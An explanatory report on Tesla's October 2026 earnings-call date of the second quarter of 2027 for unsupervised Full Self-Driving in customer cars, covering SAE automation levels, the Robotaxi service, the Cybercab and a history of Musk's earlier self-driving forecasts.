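# Tesla's October 2026 delay of unsupervised Full Self-Driving in customer cars to 2027

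## Tesla's driving software, its Robotaxi service and the Cybercab

On 21 October 2026, Tesla told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in about the second quarter of 2027. In April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had guessed the fourth quarter of 2026. Tesla also said on the October call that it was trying to deliver the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, to its first customers before the end of 2026.

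Both statements concern software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla adopted the name before the software could drive a car by itself. The version available to private owners still needs a human to watch the road, while some of Tesla's own taxis already run with nobody at the wheel.

### What owners have now

Tesla currently sells FSD (Supervised), which steers, accelerates, brakes and follows the route to a destination the driver enters. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a quarterly report to shareholders, describes a recent release that handles merges and forks, traffic lights, pedestrians and cars cutting in from the next lane. The driver can also choose whether the car stops in a car park, on the street, in a driveway or at the kerb. The driver may not need to use their hands for long stretches.

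Throughout the update, Tesla attaches a footnote to the product's name saying that the driver must actively supervise and that the software "does not make the vehicle autonomous". This means the driver stays in the seat, watches the road as if driving, and takes over at once if the car is about to do something wrong. The car may give no warning, because software that has misread a junction will often continue as if it had read it correctly.

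Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). An account of the quarter for the Chinese news site Tencent gives the same total and puts growth over twelve months at 67% (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). That is consistent with the 1.04 million subscriptions Tesla counted in the third quarter of 2025. Growth has also sped up, from about 60,000 subscriptions added in the last quarter of 2025 to about 260,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

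Tesla counts both one-time purchases and monthly plans as FSD subscriptions, but not free trials, using a definition from Musk's 2025 pay package. The 1.74 million subscriptions therefore include every car with paid access to FSD. That is roughly one in six of the slightly more than 10 million cars Tesla has delivered, some of which have since been scrapped. The share is far higher among new cars. 苏 reports that more than 75% of Tesla's third-quarter deliveries in North America came with an FSD subscription, up from just over 55% a quarter earlier.

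The figure may overstate or understate how many people the 2027 date affects. It includes drivers outside the United States, some of them in nine European Union countries, although Tesla's driverless service runs only in American cities. It also includes cars with HW3, the third generation of Tesla's in-car computer, for which Tesla has had to make a reduced "lite" version of its current software. It leaves out owners who see no point in paying for software they have to supervise but might well pay for unsupervised driving.

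### One trip at levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from level 0, where the human does all the driving, to level 5, where the system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could. The levels in between describe how the work is split between the human and the system, not how well the system drives. A car that goes a month without an error is still at level 2 if its maker relies on a human to catch its errors.

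Suppose a woman commutes 25 minutes from a suburb to the city, mostly by highway. Halfway there, roadworks have closed two lanes, and a worker with a hand-held sign is directing traffic onto the shoulder.

At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road for the whole trip. If traffic cones come into view, the driver has to judge whether the car is slowing for them and brake if it isn't. The car is not required to alert the driver, so if the driver is reading a message, nobody is checking whether the car slows. FSD (Supervised) works this way, and *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) puts Tesla's present system at level 2.

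With a level 3 car, she drives to the highway and switches the system on. She may then take her eyes off the road to answer messages or watch a film, but she cannot go to sleep or climb into the back, because she must still be ready to take over. As the car nears the roadworks, it reaches the limit of what it can handle and sounds an alert. She has several seconds to put the phone away, look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. She then drives past the worker herself.

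At level 4 she can sleep, sit in the back, or stay at home and send the car for a colleague. The car either follows the worker's sign or, if it cannot interpret the sign, stops safely. Somebody may have to move it later, but no one on board has to do anything to keep the trip safe. However, a level 4 system works only within limits that its developer sets, such as a mapped area, certain kinds of road or fair weather. If the office is two streets beyond the edge of the map, the car cannot take her to the door at level 4.

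Only levels 4 and 5 therefore count as unsupervised driving, in which nobody is responsible for watching the road or taking over. Dow rightly rules out level 3 because it still needs a driver in the driver's seat who is ready to take control. If the seat were empty, nobody could respond to the car's alert to take over. Level 3 can still feel close to unsupervised driving, since the driver may look away for an hour at a time.

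Level 4 also requires less than the word "unsupervised" may suggest, because a car qualifies even if it can drive itself in only one part of one city. Tesla could keep a promise of unsupervised driving in 2027 even if most owners could not use it where they live.

### Robotaxi

Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service, where it first ran its cars without a human in charge. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first using only the Model Y, Tesla's mid-sized sport utility vehicle. In the early months, a Tesla employee rode in every car, ready to step in. By October 2025, Tesla was running pilots in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost*.

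Early in 2026 Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin cars, according to *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026). In July it began rides without staff on board in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. That month Tesla listed those three cities, along with Austin, Dallas and Houston, as "Ramping Unsupervised", a label that does not show how many cars in each city operate without staff on board or what share of rides they carry. Tesla was also preparing to start service in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

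In the Bay Area, by contrast, a safety driver sits at the wheel and uses FSD (Supervised), the same product that private owners have, so a passenger who books a Robotaxi in San Francisco rides in a level 2 car. Tesla uses the Robotaxi name for rides both with and without a human supervising.

The service fits the description of level 4 when no employee is on board. Each car stays within a Robotaxi zone, the mapped area of a city where the service operates, and the passenger has no duties during the ride.

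### The Cybercab

Tesla designed the Cybercab solely as a robotaxi. It seats two, and its boot holds about two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags. Eight exterior cameras give the driving software its view of the road: two near the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front wing, one above the grille and one above the rear number plate. Like Tesla's other cars, it has no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, uses lidar.

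Tesla's Texas factory finished its first Cybercab in February 2026, Jewiss reports, though Tesla dates the start of production to the second quarter. Engineers then tested production cars on public roads, and in July employees began taking rides around the factory site. On 3 September the Cybercab joined the Robotaxi service in Austin, and the public could pay to ride in one for the first time. Tesla gives the factory's installed capacity as more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but warns that this is not its current production rate. On the October call Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said all the Cybercabs then being built in Texas were going into Tesla's own fleet.

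If a Model Y's software is not ready for unsupervised driving, the owner can supervise it, or switch it off and drive. A Cybercab owner can do neither, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a human who can take the controls, so a Cybercab can only operate at level 4. Dow therefore doubted that a private buyer could do anything with one at the end of 2026, some months before the date Tesla has given for unsupervised driving in customer cars.

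### Three things that "unsupervised FSD" can mean

The software is much the same in all of these vehicles. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, said on the October call that the Cybercab and the Model Ys in the Robotaxi fleet run the same software, and that customers will get it with version 15 of FSD. It is reasonable to give this software one name, but "unsupervised FSD" also refers to three different ways of using it, only one of which exists so far.

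The Robotaxi service uses a fleet of self-driving cars that Tesla owns. Tesla decides which streets the cars may use, looks after them between shifts and can take them all off the road when conditions turn bad. It doesn't have to trust anyone outside the company to do any of this.

Fleet enrolment would extend the service to private cars. An owner would add a car to the Robotaxi fleet, and Tesla would manage it while it carried paying passengers around a Robotaxi zone, on streets that Tesla's own cars already drive. However, the owner may have put off a repair or left a camera covered in mud. According to 苏's condensed record of the call, Elluswamy said that Tesla still has to connect customer cars to its geofence, the digital boundary of the zone, and to its fleet-management system.

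Personal unsupervised use is probably what most people picture when they pay for something called Full Self-Driving. The owner gets into their own car, names a destination and goes to sleep. It is the hardest of the three to deliver widely because owners also drive outside the Robotaxi zones, including on unpaved roads and in towns where Tesla has never run a taxi. Tesla could start by allowing personal use only inside the existing zones, but an owner in Ohio would then gain nothing.

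Owners could get fleet enrolment without personal unsupervised use. A Model Y could carry paying passengers in Austin during the day with nobody at the wheel, then need its owner's full attention on the evening drive home to a town outside the zone. The rest of this report uses the two terms for these separate cases, and uses "unsupervised driving" alone to mean only that no human is responsible for watching the road.

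The distinction matters for the new date because journalists who covered the October call understood that date differently. Dow took Tesla to mean that its cars would drive themselves by mid-2027 "with nobody paying any attention", which is personal unsupervised use. In 苏's account, Elluswamy was saying when the first customer cars could join the Robotaxi fleet.

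## What Tesla said on 21 October 2026

Tesla published its third-quarter results after the stock market closed on Wednesday 21 October, then took questions from investors. Shareholders had reason to ask about software. According to 苏, revenue was $28.05 billion, almost the same as a year earlier, net profit fell 43% to $787 million, and driving software was one of the quarter's clearer sources of growth.

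Elluswamy, Moravy and Musk answered the question about customers' cars, in that order. Elluswamy's answer contained the 2027 date, but journalists mostly paraphrased it, while quoting Moravy and Musk directly. Moravy's and Musk's replies are therefore useful evidence of what Elluswamy meant.

### The question and Elluswamy's answer

Private investors can submit questions before the call, and other shareholders can back them. Lambert (2026) quotes one of these questions in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*: "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?" Holders of about 1.1 million shares backed it, enough to put it among the top questions. Those shares were worth roughly $425 million at that day's closing price and made up about 0.03% of the company. Tesla does not have to answer highly ranked questions. Lambert reported the next day that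 it had skipped another leading question on the same call, about upgrades for HW3 cars.

The shareholders asked about unsupervised driving in customer-owned cars, but did not specify where the car would go or who would be in it. Elluswamy could therefore answer their question by discussing either enrolling those cars in a fleet or owners' personal use of unsupervised driving.

He gave the second quarter of 2027. Lambert names that quarter, as does Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, so it is better attested than Dow's "middle of next year". Dow treats the two as the same, but "middle of next year" is slightly looser because it could also include July, which is in the third quarter.

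Elluswamy then described how unsupervised driving in customer cars would start. According to Lambert, the first step would be fleet enrolment. Lambert contrasts this with personal unsupervised use, which he believes Musk has been selling to customers since 2016.

Two other accounts support Lambert's paraphrase. 苏's condensed record also has Elluswamy talking about geofences and fleet management. Dow's quotation from Moravy is stronger evidence. Moravy referred back to Elluswamy's answer a moment later, saying the company would learn about the things "Ashok mentioned about delivery and ownership and fleet management". He would have had little reason to bring up fleet management if Elluswamy had only been describing cars that drive their owners to work.

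Moravy's remark also suggests that some of the remaining work has little to do with how well the software drives. Somebody has to charge a taxi, clean it and collect it when it breaks down. Tesla's staff can do this for the company's cars, but with a private car, Tesla and the owner would have to agree on who does what, and on what happens if the owner wants the car back while it is carrying a passenger. Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, thinks such chores favour dedicated taxis, which Tesla's competitors use. If Hogan is right, fleet enrolment could arrive on time and still attract few owners.

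### Cybercabs by the end of the year

In the same answer, Moravy said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year", according to Dow's transcription. Hogan's transcription differs slightly but also has "trying". Dow quotes Moravy as saying that Tesla was producing "a lot" in Texas, while Hogan quotes him as saying that Tesla was producing them "on the line". Hogan puts total output at a few hundred cars, so "a lot" could mislead.

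Moravy said that Tesla aimed to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. It would "start small", he said, and increase deliveries as it learned how private ownership of such a car works. Several journalists reported this aim as a certainty. Hogan's article begins by saying that Tesla will deliver the cars to customers by the end of the year, and Dow's says that Tesla will sell them. Potter's headline does the same, although his first sentence says only that Tesla "wants" to.

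He did not say who the customers would be. Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, took him to mean other transport companies, while Hogan thought he meant private buyers. Both readings were reasonable in October, because Tesla had been looking for companies to buy fleets of Cybercabs. The orders Tesla opened in November support Hogan's reading. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reported a price of $29,990 plus $299 a month for selected customers, and 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, added that Tesla was offering them the car for personal use.

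Musk spoke after Moravy and narrowed the plan further. He said the Cybercab would mainly be "transport as a service", meaning people would pay for rides in it rather than buy one. Tesla would own "the vast majority" of them. He said the cars people would want to own were the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster, a sports car that Tesla has yet to put into production. Hogan saw this as a retreat, because when Musk unveiled the Cybercab he emphasized that an owner's car could earn money by giving rides.

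Musk's remark seems to conflict with Moravy's. Moravy had just said that Tesla would eventually deliver mainly autonomous vehicles to its customers, starting with the Cybercab. The two remarks are consistent if Moravy was talking about everything Tesla will sell in the long run and Musk only about the Cybercab. In that case, most people who come to own a self-driving Tesla will own another model, and Elluswamy's date matters far more to them than Moravy's.

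The two dates also seem to be in the wrong order. A privately owned Cybercab is a customer's car, so if Tesla delivers one in December 2026 that drives unsupervised, a customer will have unsupervised driving at least three months before the quarter Elluswamy named. Dow's doubts about the Cybercab assume that the 2027 date applies to it, but Elluswamy was more likely talking about the Teslas people already own. A private Cybercab is the same machine as the ones in Tesla's fleet, so Tesla could allow it to drive unsupervised in the same Robotaxi zones sooner than it could a five-year-old Model 3. But nobody drew this distinction on the call, so Tesla could count a few private Cybercabs as having met the date.

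### What Tesla left open

Tesla gave no date for personal unsupervised use. Elluswamy presented fleet enrolment as the way to begin, which implied that more would follow, but he did not say what or when. It is also unclear whether an owner in Austin could ride in her own car while it was enrolled.

Elluswamy didn't name any cities either. Lambert counted six metropolitan areas with a Robotaxi service in October. Owners in those areas might expect to be included, though Tesla could easily begin with a single city, as it did with Robotaxi in 2025. Owners elsewhere had no basis for guessing whether they would be included.

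Tesla also did not say how many cars would be included, which makes the date easier to meet than it sounds. If Tesla enrolled twenty owners' cars in Austin in the last week of June 2027, it could fairly say that it had brought unsupervised driving to customer cars in the second quarter, even though almost every other owner still had to supervise.

Tesla also gave no price. For fleet enrolment, that would be the owner's share of each fare and any fee Tesla charges for managing the car. Owners need both figures to judge whether the income would cover the extra tyres, electricity and cleaning, and the faster loss of resale value.

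Perhaps the most serious gap is liability. With FSD (Supervised), the driver is the obvious person to hold responsible after a crash, but an enrolled car carrying a passenger has no driver. If it brakes late and hits a cyclist, the fault might lie with Tesla, whose software was driving and which was managing the trip, or with the owner, who may have let the brake pads wear down. Before enrolling, a careful owner would want to know who would pay for such a crash. An offer by Tesla to cover crash claims would also be better evidence of its confidence than a date, because Tesla would lose money if it were wrong.

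### How journalists described the date

Writers have called the second quarter of 2027 either a promise or a target. Lambert wrote on 22 October that Tesla was "promising" unsupervised FSD in customer cars the following year. Potter wrote on the car site Motor1 that Elluswamy had set an "internal target". Moravy and Musk used neither word in the remarks that journalists quoted.

"Internal target" is the more misleading of the two, though "target" alone would be defensible. A company normally sets an internal target for its own staff and keeps it from outsiders, often choosing an earlier date than it expects to meet. Elluswamy gave this date to shareholders in answer to a question they had asked in public. If he used the word "internal", the date would be less firm than other accounts suggest, but Potter quotes nobody saying it and credits the technology site TechCrunch for his information.

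"Promise" is too strong a word. Tesla's investor-relations staff say that dates given on these calls are not commitments. Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the April call opens with Travis Axelrod, the head of investor relations, explaining that the executives' comments reflect "our predictions and expectations as of today" and that events could turn out differently. Listed American companies routinely give such warnings, largely for legal reasons, but this one fairly describes what Elluswamy offered, which was a forecast. Lambert has a point when he hears a promise in it, because Tesla has for years sold the software partly on what it will later do. But Tesla made that promise in its sales pitch, and the date given in October is only the company's latest estimate of when it will keep it.

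Journalists also disagreed about how much the date covers. Lambert's headline limits it to Robotaxi zones, as does Loupia's (2026) article for the French technology site Clubic, *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*. Dow gave no such limit.

Lambert inferred this limit himself and does not attribute it to Elluswamy. The inference is sound, because a car that works for a ride-hailing fleet works where the fleet does. However, Lambert refers to the places where Robotaxi "already operates", and the zones that exist in mid-2027, which are the relevant ones, could be a good deal larger. 刘 reports that the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by 3 December.

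Loupia describes letting one's own Tesla drive unsupervised in the districts that Robotaxi serves, which readers could easily take to mean personal trips there. Elluswamy seems to have been describing cars working in a taxi fleet. The body of Lambert's article is the version closest to what the evidence supports, if it is read as an account of how Tesla intends to begin and not of everything Tesla will ever allow.

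The news agencies add little about the date itself. *特斯拉财报会* (2026), a report of the call by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press), leads with Tesla's largest order backlog in four years, then covers Musk's plans for Robotaxi, the humanoid robot Optimus and a chip factory. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), published in July, three months before the call, noted that Tesla had expanded its service to only a handful of cities since the Austin launch. Moravy's "trying" and "start small" would fit the more cautious tone Reuters had described, though a date for customers' cars only two or three quarters away fits it less well.

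### Whether "delay" is the right word

Lambert wrote that Tesla "pushes" the date to 2027, and Loupia used the French equivalent, *repousse*. A defender of Tesla could object that Musk had offered the fourth quarter of 2026 only as a guess, so there was nothing to push back.

The objection is partly right, because Tesla missed an estimate rather than breaking a commitment, and it would be wrong to describe the October statement as cancelling a launch. But people also use "delay" for forecasts. Passengers call a flight delayed when its listed departure changes from nine to eleven, even if the airline never guaranteed nine. Tesla's chief executive had given investors one date, and six months later his head of AI gave them a later one. "Delay" is fair as long as it is clear that the original date was an estimate.

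The delay from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 is between three and nine months, depending on when in each quarter the release falls. Measured from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the other, it is six months, about as long as the time between the April and October calls. On Tesla's own estimates, an owner waiting for the software was therefore no nearer to it on 21 October than in April, since the middle of the target quarter was about seven months away on both dates. Tesla may well have made progress in the meantime but found more left to do than it expected.

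In Tesla's favour, it changed its estimate about ten weeks before the original quarter ended, instead of letting the date pass without comment. Dow did not treat the answer as a delay. He compared it with what he described as Tesla's usual answer, "end of next year", and by that standard the middle of next year is unusually soon.

"Delay" may also be too mild a word. If Musk was thinking in April of cars that drive their owners around, Tesla has since scaled back the plan as well as moved the date, because fleet enrolment is a smaller thing to deliver. An owner who wanted to sleep on the way to work would have gone from a guess of late 2026 to no date.

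### Statements since the call

Tesla's next big occasion to repeat or change the date was its annual shareholder meeting in Austin on 3 December. The formal votes ended quickly and left the main part of the meeting to Musk, according to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026).

Musk also gave dates for other products at the meeting. 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) lists Cybercab sales in December, mass production of Optimus in the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries of the Roadster in 2028. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that Musk spoke of selling "a few" Cybercabs that month while Tesla finished some software that private owners would need. Neither Levin nor 刘 mentions a date for unsupervised driving in the cars that customers already have.

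Tesla's closest statement on the subject is reported in 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the meeting, which says that all of Tesla's models should be able to join the Robotaxi fleet in future. This is compatible with Elluswamy's plan but weaker than what he said in October, because it gives no year and doesn't specify whether the cars would belong to Tesla or to private owners.

The second quarter of 2027 came up at the meeting in connection with AI5, the successor to the AI4 computer in Tesla's current cars, rather than unsupervised driving. Musk expects Tesla to begin mass production of AI5 then. Neither 刘 nor 财闻 reports him saying that unsupervised driving in customer cars is waiting for the new chip, and 财闻 links the chip to Optimus instead.

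Musk's silence about the date is only weak evidence that he had begun to doubt it, since he may have had nothing to add six weeks after the call.

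## Tesla's earlier dates and what became of them

Elon Musk has predicted self-driving Teslas since 2013, when he said a car should be able to drive 90% of miles by itself within three years. Critics often list the dates that have passed. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026), a hostile report on the April call, lists full autonomy by 2018, a million robotaxis by 2020 and unsupervised FSD by June 2025.

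Those forecasts were about different things. The 2018 date was for a car that would drive its owner anywhere. Most of the million robotaxis were to be owners' cars working in a taxi fleet. The June 2025 date was for Tesla's own taxis in one city, and Tesla partly met it.

The table below therefore gives the kind of use first in each forecast. The quoted words are Musk's.

| When | Forecast | For when | What happened |
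|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Hardware: all new Teslas have the equipment for full self-driving | At once | In April 2026 Musk said that even HW3, a later computer, could not manage unsupervised driving |
| October 2016 | Demonstration: a Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then, or by a later date of August 2018 |
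| April 2019 | Mainly fleet enrolment: "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Robotaxi opened in June 2025, with Tesla's own cars |
| January 2025 | Own fleet: unsupervised FSD "as a paid service in Austin" | June 2025 | Paid rides began on 22 June, with an employee in each car |
| April 2025 | Personal use: owners can sleep on the way in "many cities in the US" | End of 2025 | Not delivered |
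| July 2025 | Personal use: unsupervised "in certain geographies" | End of 2025 | Not delivered |
| July 2025 | Fleet enrolment: owners can "add or subtract their car" | 2026, "confidently" | In October 2026 Tesla gave the second quarter of 2027 |
| July 2025 | Own fleet: rides for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Tesla was serving Austin and the Bay Area |
| October 2025 | Own fleet: no safety staff in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Public rides without staff began in January 2026, in some cars |
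| October 2025 | Own fleet: service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Tesla reached eight in November 2026, counting the Bay Area |
| January 2026 | Use not stated: about 10 billion miles of training data needed | No date | The fleet passed 10 billion miles in early May 2026, and no release followed |
| January 2026 | Cybercab: production starts | April 2026 | Production started, slowly; public rides began on 3 September |
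| April 2026 | Own fleet: "a dozen states" | End of 2026 | Two states by early December |
| April 2026 | Customer cars, probably personal use: "probably in the fourth quarter" | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Tesla gave a later date in October |
| July 2026 | Customer cars: no date given | None | Tesla gave a date three months later |
| October 2026 | Customer cars, starting with fleet enrolment | Second quarter of 2027 | Still open |

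### Dates for private cars

The coast-to-coast drive was the easiest of these forecasts to meet. Musk described a car leaving a home in Los Angeles, dropping its passenger in Times Square and then parking itself, without anyone touching anything, including the charger. Tesla could have picked the route and the weather, and kept trying until one attempt worked. In February 2018 Musk said Tesla could probably do it in three months, or "six months at the outside". Tesla missed its date even for this one chosen trip, which suggests that the software was a long way from working on every trip an owner might make.

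In April 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*, describes this as a pledge about Tesla's fleet, but Musk expected owners to add their own cars to it and gave them a cost per mile. He also said the cars would need no human oversight by the second quarter of 2020. Tesla's current date for fleet enrolment is the second quarter of 2027, seven years later.

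Each year from 2020 to 2023, Musk predicted that Tesla's cars would reach full autonomy, or drive better than a human, by the end of that year. In July 2023 he added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Tesla expanded access to the test version of FSD in November 2022, offering it to every North American owner who had paid for FSD, roughly as Musk had forecast that August, but drivers still had to supervise it.

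Musk's forecasts for private cars became narrower during 2025. In April he said the "acid test" was whether an owner could fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination, and he was confident that this would be possible in many American cities by December. By July he thought only that personal use would be possible in certain places. In October he still described the change as simple. Tesla's *TSLA* (2025), a transcript of that month's earnings call, quotes him as saying that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that would become self-driving "with a software update". Tesla had not released such an update by the end of the year.

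Musk also forecast in July 2025 that owners could add their cars to the fleet in 2026, a year he named "confidently". This forecast is the best one to compare with the date Tesla gave in October 2026, because both are about fleet enrolment. The new date is at least three months after the end of 2026.

Tesla has let one buyer's car drive itself on public roads. In June 2025 a new Model Y travelled about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its buyer's apartment building with nobody on board and, according to Musk, with no remote help. Musk had given a date for the trip, and Tesla met it. On delivery Tesla switched the car back to FSD (Supervised), so the buyer had to watch the road from then on.

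### Dates for Tesla's own cars

Tesla has done better with the taxis it runs itself. In mid-January 2025, Hetzner reported that Musk meant to launch unsupervised FSD in Texas that year. Two weeks later Musk said it would launch in Austin in June, and the service opened there on 22 June. However, an employee in the front passenger seat was still responsible for watching the road and had a button that could stop the car, so Tesla had met the date without yet delivering unsupervised driving. Some of the Austin cars began driving unsupervised in January 2026, seven months late.

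According to Tesla Magz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* (2025), Tesla said in October 2025 that it expected to remove safety staff from cars in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. In early December, Musk repeated that Austin would go unsupervised that month. Electrek reported that he and Elluswamy instead ended the month by posting videos of themselves in what they described as unsupervised Robotaxis. Passengers got their first such rides about three weeks into January. Those rides came only slightly late, but with just a few cars, Tesla was still well short of removing safety staff across large parts of Austin.

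Tesla missed its targets for new cities by a wider margin. It had hoped to serve 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed, with Nevada, Florida and Arizona among the likely places. It was serving two when the year ended. In January 2026 it planned to add seven cities in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had started service only in Dallas and Houston. Three Florida cities followed in July.

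The Cybercab was largely on time. In October 2024 Musk expected production in 2026, while admitting that he tended "to be a little optimistic with time frames". He later narrowed this to April 2026, and on that month's earnings call he said production had just begun. The public could ride in one from September. Tesla can estimate how long a new production line will take because it has opened many, but its engineers could not know how many problems they had yet to find in unsupervised driving.

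### Ten billion miles

In January 2026 Musk gave a distance instead of a date. The chipmaker Nvidia had just announced that it would work with carmakers on self-driving, and Tesla's supporters replied that Nvidia had far less experience of real roads. Musk added that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has "a super long tail of complexity", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). By a long tail he meant the huge number of rare situations, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, that a car may meet only once in many thousands of miles.

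Musk did not say how to count those miles. Journalists used Tesla's published total for miles driven by owners with FSD (Supervised) on, which was nearly 6 billion at the end of September 2025. If training data also includes recordings from cars that people were driving themselves, Tesla might have passed 10 billion miles before Musk wrote the post.

Tesla's fleet reached 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving in early May 2026 by the published count, according to Tesla North's *Tesla needed 10 billion miles to unlock true self driving* (2026). Carscoops gives a total of 10.03 billion, including more than 3.7 billion in cities. In January, Electrek had thought the data might be ready in July. The fleet got there sooner because owners were using the software much more. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) puts the fleet's daily distance at 14 million miles at the start of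 the year and 29 million by late April.

Even if that daily figure then stopped growing, the fleet would have driven nearly 15 billion miles by the October call, about 50% more than Musk's threshold. Tesla's date for customer cars was still at least five months away.

Strictly, none of this proves Musk wrong, because he wrote that Tesla needed 10 billion miles, not that 10 billion would be enough. The remark therefore doesn't belong on lists of his missed dates, but Tesla's supporters also can't use the milestone as evidence that a release is near.

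Electrek also objected that Musk used to put the requirement at 6 billion miles, a total the fleet reached only about three months before he named the higher one. Neither figure has been much help to owners in estimating how long they will wait, and the two may not be comparable. In 2016 Musk described billions of miles as something regulators would want to see, while in 2026 he meant what the software needed to learn.

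### From April to October 2026

Asked on 22 April about unsupervised Full Self-Driving in customer cars, Musk replied, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter." According to the transcript, he added that the release would be gradual. Tesla would first confirm that an area was safe, since some cities have complicated junctions, poor road markings or difficult weather.

He was probably talking about personal unsupervised use. He spoke of releasing the software "to the customer fleet", which is how Tesla describes sending an update to owners. In his next answer he said a new computer would allow older cars to "enter the Robotaxi fleet and have unsupervised FSD", as if those were two separate benefits. Both remarks suggest that the fleet enrolment plan Lambert reported in October was smaller than the earlier plan, as well as later.

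Other remarks on the April call suggested that the fourth quarter was too early. Musk called version 14.3 of the software the last piece of the puzzle for unsupervised driving, but thought Tesla should not expand to a very large scale before version 15, which would be safer. He hoped to have version 15 by the end of 2026 and "certainly by early next year". In October Elluswamy said customers would get unsupervised driving with version 15. A listener in April who assumed an early-2027 release and a few months of testing could have estimated a date close to the second quarter of 2027 from Musk's remarks.

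Nobody gave a date for customer cars on Tesla's July earnings call. In Tesla's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call with a Chinese translation, Elluswamy addressed the shareholders' questions about Robotaxi in one prepared statement. He said that version 15 consisted of about seven large pieces of work and that Tesla had merged 40% of them into the software its taxis were using. But Musk did say that self-driving would come to the Semi, Tesla's lorry, around the end of 2026 or early 2027. He said the Semi would have to wait so that it did not distract engineers from the Model 3, the Model Y and the Cybercab.

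Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check*, noticed that Musk had become more cautious about Robotaxi on this call. The fourth quarter was ten weeks away, and Musk could easily have repeated April's guess if Tesla still believed it. This makes Musk's silence on 3 December about the 2027 date slightly more significant, though a single precedent is weak evidence.

The April and October forecasts were equally far from their targets:

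- From 22 April to 1 October 2026, when the fourth quarter began, is 8 days in April, 153 from May to September and 1 in October, which makes 162.
- From 21 October 2026 to 1 April 2027, when the second quarter begins, is 10 days in October, 151 from November to March and 1 in April, which also makes 162.

The two calls were 182 days apart, and the start of Tesla's target quarter slipped by the same number of days, so the target was as far away on the second call as it had been on the first.

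The exact match is partly due to the calendar. Tesla holds its calls about three weeks into a quarter and gives its forecasts in whole quarters, so any two answers of "two quarters from now" will come out almost the same. Two answers are also not enough to show that the date will keep receding. A third would be more worrying. If Tesla said in April 2027 that customer cars would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter, the forecast would have stayed about two quarters away for a full year.

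### Caution as an explanation

Tesla says it is going slowly to be safe. On the April call, Musk said that "rigorous validation" limited Robotaxi's expansion and that he did not want a single accidental injury. In July he also gave a commercial reason. He said that tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year with little press coverage, but if a Robotaxi injured one person, it would make headlines around the world and regulators would clamp down at once.

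Musk calls the remaining work a "march of nines". Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts failures to a tenth. A car that completes 99% of its trips without help will impress anyone who tries it for an afternoon, but someone who commutes to and from work in it five days a week could expect a failure about every ten weeks, which might kill them if they were asleep.

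This plausibly explains why the software has taken so long, since a car can do well in test drives years before its rare failures are found and fixed. It is a weaker excuse for the forecasts, because Musk has long understood the problem and could have allowed time for safety checks when giving dates. In May 2017 he said that nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed once in a thousand times, but in the same answer he predicted that drivers could sleep at the wheel in about two years.

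Tesla's executives have also been inconsistent about whether safety is what holds the company back. On the April call, Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked which safety measures Tesla used and how it was performing on them. Elluswamy said that Tesla tracked all the measures Langan had mentioned, but he gave no figures. Musk then said that much of what held Robotaxi back was "not safety issues, but convenience issues". His examples were cars that would not cross railway lines, cars that kept circling the block because roadworks had closed the turning they needed to take, and a line of cars in Austin that got stuck behind a bus that a Waymo car had hit.

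Both explanations can be true. A car that stops whenever its software has low confidence will rarely hurt anyone, but it will block junctions. If Tesla makes it stop less often, some of the danger may return. Tesla would have to solve both problems together, which is harder than Musk's word "convenience" suggests.

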